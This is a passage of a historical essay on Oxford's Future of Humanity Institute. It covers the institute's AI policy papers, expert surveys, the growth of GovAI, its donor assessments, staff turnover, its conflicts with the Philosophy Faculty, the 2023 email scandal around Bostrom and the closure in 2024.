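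According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Brundage worked on a game-theoretic model of openness, which he was turning into a computer simulation at the end of 2016. The model does not seem to have been published as a separate paper. In his doctoral dissertation, Brundage thanks David Kristoffersson for engineering work on one of several formal modelling projects. That project may well be the openness simulation, since FHI had taken Kristoffersson on temporarily in 2016.

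### What a good policy would look like

In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, tried to say what any policy for superintelligence should achieve. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with different political ideologies, because they did not want to choose between those ideologies. They call this a "vector field" approach in the later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020).

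Let X be the weight a person gives economic equality today, and Y the special circumstances of a world with superintelligence. The task is to find f_Y(X), the weight the same person should give equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f_Y adds a fixed amount to X, so an egalitarian and a libertarian would both shift by the same amount and still disagree. The method works only if such patterns exist, because otherwise f_Y would just list a separate answer for each ideology.

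The proposals come under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** Societies should put more effort into AI safety and into preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation. They should also avoid wasting the unusually large gains that superintelligence could bring.
- **Allocation:** Everyone would bear some of the risk, so everyone should receive some of the benefit.
- **Population:** Policy should protect digital minds from mistreatment and deal with the possibility that they multiply very quickly.
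- **Process:** Decision-makers need to understand the technology, act fast and adapt to conditions that nobody has experienced.

By far the most contentious suggestion Bostrom and colleagues make under efficiency is that it might be worth favouring a path that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. Anyone who objected to Bostrom's treatment of power in the openness paper would object to this too.

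The paper contains no concrete policies and acknowledges that these would take further work. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader on the forum LessWrong wrote that they were unsure what the paper was for and why anyone should list such considerations so early. Their best guess was that Bostrom was starting a policy group led by Dafoe. In an article of about 2018 that accompanies Kumar's list, Jade Leung, one of the group's researchers, said that they still had no sufficiently robust and concrete advice for the near term. Three years after the grant, SAIRC had produced a research agenda and a community, but not the policies that its proposal had promised governments.

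### The misuse report

Brundage's largest project at FHI dealt with a nearer danger, the use of AI by bad actors. In February 2017 he helped run a SAIRC workshop on the subject in Oxford. FHI expected participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. His main collaborator was Shahar Avin of CSER. A year later they and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which combined the workshop's findings with later research. The co-authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

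"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers roughly the five years after its publication in 2018. It describes how an attacker might use what AI could already do in research, and illustrates this with short fictional scenarios. Its central idea is that AI lowers the cost of attacks that used to need skilled labour. A fraudster in 2018 could send one crude email to a million people or spend hours writing a convincing one for a single victim, but with AI could send convincing emails to a million people.

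That example belongs to the digital domain, the first of three in the report. The physical domain covers the threat from drones and other robots. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. The political domain covers fabricated video, propaganda tailored to each reader, and governments that use AI to find dissidents.

The authors made four broad recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should consider how others might misuse their work. The field should borrow good practice from computer security, where experts have long experience of disclosing dangerous flaws responsibly. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

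They also suggested that researchers might sometimes delay or limit publication, which was bound to be controversial in a field that publishes almost everything. OpenAI tried this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, beginning with the smallest version. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then and helped to plan the release, as Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* describes. Some machine learning researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing academics from checking its work. Shevlane later used the release as a case study in an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers limit the sharing of their work.

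The report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which is a weakness because it could hardly turn out to be wrong. But its digital forecast looks good in 2026. Attackers use AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and more cheaply, although this took more than five years to become common, and fabricated video is an ordinary part of politics. There is less evidence for the physical scenarios.

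### The survey of AI researchers

Dafoe also worked on a survey with Katja Grace, another FHI associate, and with John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. In 2016 they wrote to all the authors from the previous year's meetings of two leading machine learning conferences. Of 1,634 people, 352 replied, or 21%. The results came out in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

In the survey's main question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and although this sounds like much the same question, their 50% date was 122 years away. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording shaped their answers. The median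 respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The table compares the original with the 2023 version.

| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 15% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | About 2061 | 2047 |
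| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | About 2138 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

The main date in the surveys barely moved between 2016 and 2022, when it was about 2060, and then fell by 13 years in a single year, after ChatGPT had appeared. This does not match Sandberg's description of the follow-ups as showing ever shorter timelines. The researchers surveyed seem to have reacted to progress more than they foresaw it. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, and language models could do this by the end of 2022. Sandberg doubts that such surveys forecast well, but thinks it useful to know what people in the field believe. The 2018 version of FHI's policy paper cites the result as evidence that many experts take the prospect seriously.

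### From a research group to GovAI

In 2016 Flynn and Dafoe set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. Its subjects included the domestic and international politics of AI, ways to keep peace between the great powers, and how much different countries were investing. The group was too large to consist of FHI employees, but it let FHI find out who could do the work before FHI had money or posts for them.

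The group's successor was the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. Accounts differ on when it began. Sandberg dates both the launch and Dafoe's arrival to 2017, while the University of Oxford dates the centre to 2018 and Dafoe's employment to 4 September of that year. GovAI dates its own start to 2016, which includes the period of the volunteer group. Open Philanthropy supported Dafoe's research in 2017, when he was still at Yale, and then gave £323,646 for him to continue it at FHI. He most likely led the programme from Yale for its first year.

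Dafoe wrote most of the programme's research agenda, published in 2018. It divided the field into the likely course of the technology, the competing interests of states and companies, and the institutions people would ideally want. The programme's early work was more empirical than Bostrom's papers. In a report on China's AI strategy, Jeffrey Ding challenged common beliefs about the country's rivalry with the United States. Leung studied relations between governments and the companies building advanced AI. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits from AI.

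GovAI grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions. It is now an independent organisation led by Ben Garfinkel, who had joined FHI as a researcher in 2018. It advises governments and companies, and much of its research concerns the regulation of the most capable models and the computing power needed to train them.

Training has become as important as research to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that GovAI hosted 36 people on three-month fellowships in 2024, 50% more than the year before, while applications rose from 670 to 9,700. Former fellows have gone to the European Union's AI Office, the British and American governments, and Google DeepMind. In a survey, they estimated that the programme had advanced their careers by a year on average. The rise in applications is better evidence of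 demand for the training than the survey is of its effect, because people who won such scarce places would probably have done well anyway.

Dafoe moved to DeepMind in 2021 and now directs its work on frontier safety and governance. Flynn went to CSET and ran unsuccessfully for the US Congress in Oregon in 2022.

Brundage stayed at OpenAI for six years. In 2020 he led a large report on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety. The report recommended audits by outsiders. The University of Oxford counted the report among FHI's achievements and described Brundage as leading FHI's contributors, although by the university's own dates he had left FHI in 2018. He resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted to work on AI policy more independently. He has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of the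 leading AI companies.

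## Staff turnover, university rules and outside assessments

### What two donors thought of FHI

Two outsiders assessed FHI around the end of 2016 while deciding whether to give it money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains the larger decision, a grant of £1,620,452 in March 2017. FHI planned to add £1m of this to its reserves of about £327,000 and spend the rest on junior staff.

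FHI was spending about £1m a year, so its old reserves would have lasted about four months. Most of its income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. Open Philanthropy hoped that a year's reserves would let FHI make job offers without waiting for grant decisions, and keep people on when one grant ended before the next began.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) expected its funds and pledges to last until early 2020 if it hired three more people and then stopped growing. It said it would probably spend any further money on machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy.

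Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more such work. He also valued the breadth of FHI's researchers and their work with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions.

Open Philanthropy had substantial reservations about FHI. Junior researchers got little attention from anyone senior, and Beckstead's team thought more guidance might help these researchers choose better projects or carry them out better. FHI had little experience of policy work. Its skills in machine learning and biotechnology were also limited, though Open Philanthropy was optimistic that the recent hires would help.

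The biggest difficulty for a funder was that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who spent little time guiding junior staff. Open Philanthropy therefore expected extra money to bring diminishing returns. If, hypothetically, Bostrom accounted for half of the value FHI produced, doubling everyone else's output would raise the total by only 50%.

Open Philanthropy was not an impartial assessor of FHI. It counted FHI's sympathy with effective altruism as a strength. FHI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation before publication, so its private criticism may have been harsher than what it published.

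The other assessment came from a private donor, who wrote under a pseudonym in December 2016 and compared the main organisations working on AI risk. The donor read their papers from that year and judged what each one added, and whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. The donor also compared each organisation's output with its spending, which was £1.1m (about $1.4m) for FHI and about $1.75m for MIRI.

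The donor was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful than that MIRI's would, because FHI's dealt more directly with the problem, and ranked the paper on interruptible agents among the best of the year. The donor also praised Evans's work on preferences, but objected that many combinations of values and biases could explain the same behaviour and that his method could not tell them apart. However, the donor thought that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and decided to give to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI.

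This was one person's judgement, and the donor admitted not following some of the mathematics. It covered a single year and left out conferences, informal advice and training, which were a large part of FHI's work. The donor had also interned at MIRI and had once applied for a job at FHI.

The two assessments differ on how much FHI depended on its director. The donor thought that people other than Bostrom had done FHI's best work of 2016, whereas Beckstead gave most weight to Bostrom's 2014 book. Both could be right, but the donor's favorite paper is little evidence about the new recruits, because its FHI author, Armstrong, had been there since 2011.

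### Why staff were hard to keep

Some of the turnover was deliberate. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years because, as Sandberg explains, it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford. Short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to "maybe" 30% of the people it hired, which would mean that most had to leave when their first contract ended. The estimate covers FHI's whole history, so the rate for the 2015 and 2016 recruits may have differed.

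Sandberg thinks the short contracts also favoured people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. The contracts probably favoured young researchers too, since an established academic with a permanent job and a family would have had to give up much more for two years at FHI. But young researchers were also more likely to need the supervision that Open Philanthropy found lacking.

Pay was a further difficulty that donations could not solve. Ough points out in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that new staff had to fit into Oxford's pay structure however much money FHI had. In Ough's later book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom gives the example of a volunteer, evidently Carrick Flynn, who became a junior administrator on "next to nothing" although he could have joined a leading New York law firm.

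Machine learning researchers could also earn much more elsewhere, since AI companies were competing for them and FHI was offering postdoctoral salaries. This probably made them harder to keep. But Leike, the clearest case of a move to industry, gave scientific reasons for leaving, and there is little direct evidence that the others left because of pay.

According to Sandberg, the university's appointment rules made it "nearly impossible" to hire senior people from disciplines outside philosophy. Hiring a senior computer scientist would have been an obvious way to remedy the lack of guidance, so the rules may partly explain a weakness that Open Philanthropy attributed mainly to how Bostrom chose to spend his time.

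Sandberg adds that the university's preference for conventional academic careers sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had once lost a recruit because of the faculty's delays.

### A large grant that FHI could not spend

FHI nevertheless kept growing. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and the long-term future. The largest parts were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity researchers and for GovAI.

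FHI set up the Research Scholars Programme to address a recruitment problem. Plenty of people applied for its jobs, but according to Sandberg many were too absorbed in narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn and explore. FHI also began to fund doctoral students from across the university.

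Just before the pandemic, FHI reached its peak of around 40 staff, not counting interns and visitors. Research meetings were standing room only. The support staff were under severe strain, and Bostrom recalls that Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Sandberg concedes that FHI was slow to replace its informal habits with a structure suited to its size.

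Even so, a large part of the 2018 money remained unspent, though Sandberg does not say how much. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments, and then its hiring freezes.

The full award came to almost £4.5m a year, more than three times what FHI expected to spend in 2017. At the 2017 rate of some £54,000 per head, 40 people would have cost about £2.2m a year, so FHI would have needed roughly 80 to use it all. Costs per head had probably risen by then, but not enough for 40 people to use the full award. Open Philanthropy had made part of the award conditional on successful hiring. It had committed $12.3m by its last update, roughly two-thirds of the maximum at the exchange rates of the time, so some of the money may never have reached Oxford.

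The best-known example of the administrative burden involved a small grant. After both the funder and the university had approved it, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before the money appeared in the faculty's accounts and they could spend it. They called this amount of work "one Oxford". The story comes from FHI's side and describes one grant, so it cannot show how typical the delay was or how many of the emails a more experienced applicant could have avoided.

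Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money, but the expansion never happened. He told Ough that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he meant to hire outside software engineers.

### The freeze and the closure

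In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. This began the institute's final decline, because it employed most people for two or three years and could no longer replace those who left. Negotiations occasionally lifted the freeze, but by June 2022 GovAI had already left and the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

FHI's members thought the faculty meant to strangle the institute. Several told Ough that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018; the chair declined to comment. In 2019, staff listed threats to FHI's survival, many of them administrative, including a hiring freeze. FHI later persuaded Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. Staff said Oxford reacted badly to the request.

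The faculty also had grounds for complaint. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Its staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the bills. These small matters made work for administrators who gained little from FHI's success.

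Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI from 2011 and then became the first executive director of CSER, thought FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's chief administrator as a petty tyrant. He says he began meeting the administrator once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure. This is good evidence that the conflict was avoidable in the early years, though it doesn't show that the same approach would have worked after 2018.

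Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom considered the letter well meant but said it set FHI back about a year because it reached the faculty. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, was harsher, telling Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic" leadership had overridden signs of trouble.

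Sandberg accepts part of this, writing that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and made serious mistakes in how it communicated with other parts of Oxford. His admission carries some weight because he was loyal to FHI and otherwise blames the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute also supports the point, since it worked on related questions in the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Its research was more recognisably academic, and the faculty could evidently accept an institute of this general kind.

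A public scandal followed in January 2023 over an email Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it he wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He added that most people would take the statement as hatred, and he used a racial slur to paraphrase what they would hear. When he learned that a critic was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology in which he called it "disgusting". He also wrote in the apology that whether genes contributed to such differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology.

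The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and for seven months he could not contact his colleagues. They told Ough that the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone except its director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

The scandal cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter whom Oxford had consulted about FHI's position in the university wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal. The scandal may have made FHI harder to save. Senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded. Many were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection.

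In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has never publicly explained in detail why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the closure had been a "difficult decision" and thanked FHI's researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. His account therefore relies mostly on people from FHI, although he reports their failings as well as their grievances. The magazine that published his article discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy.

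Bostrom gives the only specific reason for the closure. He says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg's account of the unspent grant also refers to a shortage of administrative capacity. FHI's members blame the shortage on the faculty's rules and slow procedures, while their critics think FHI used up much of that capacity in unnecessary disputes.
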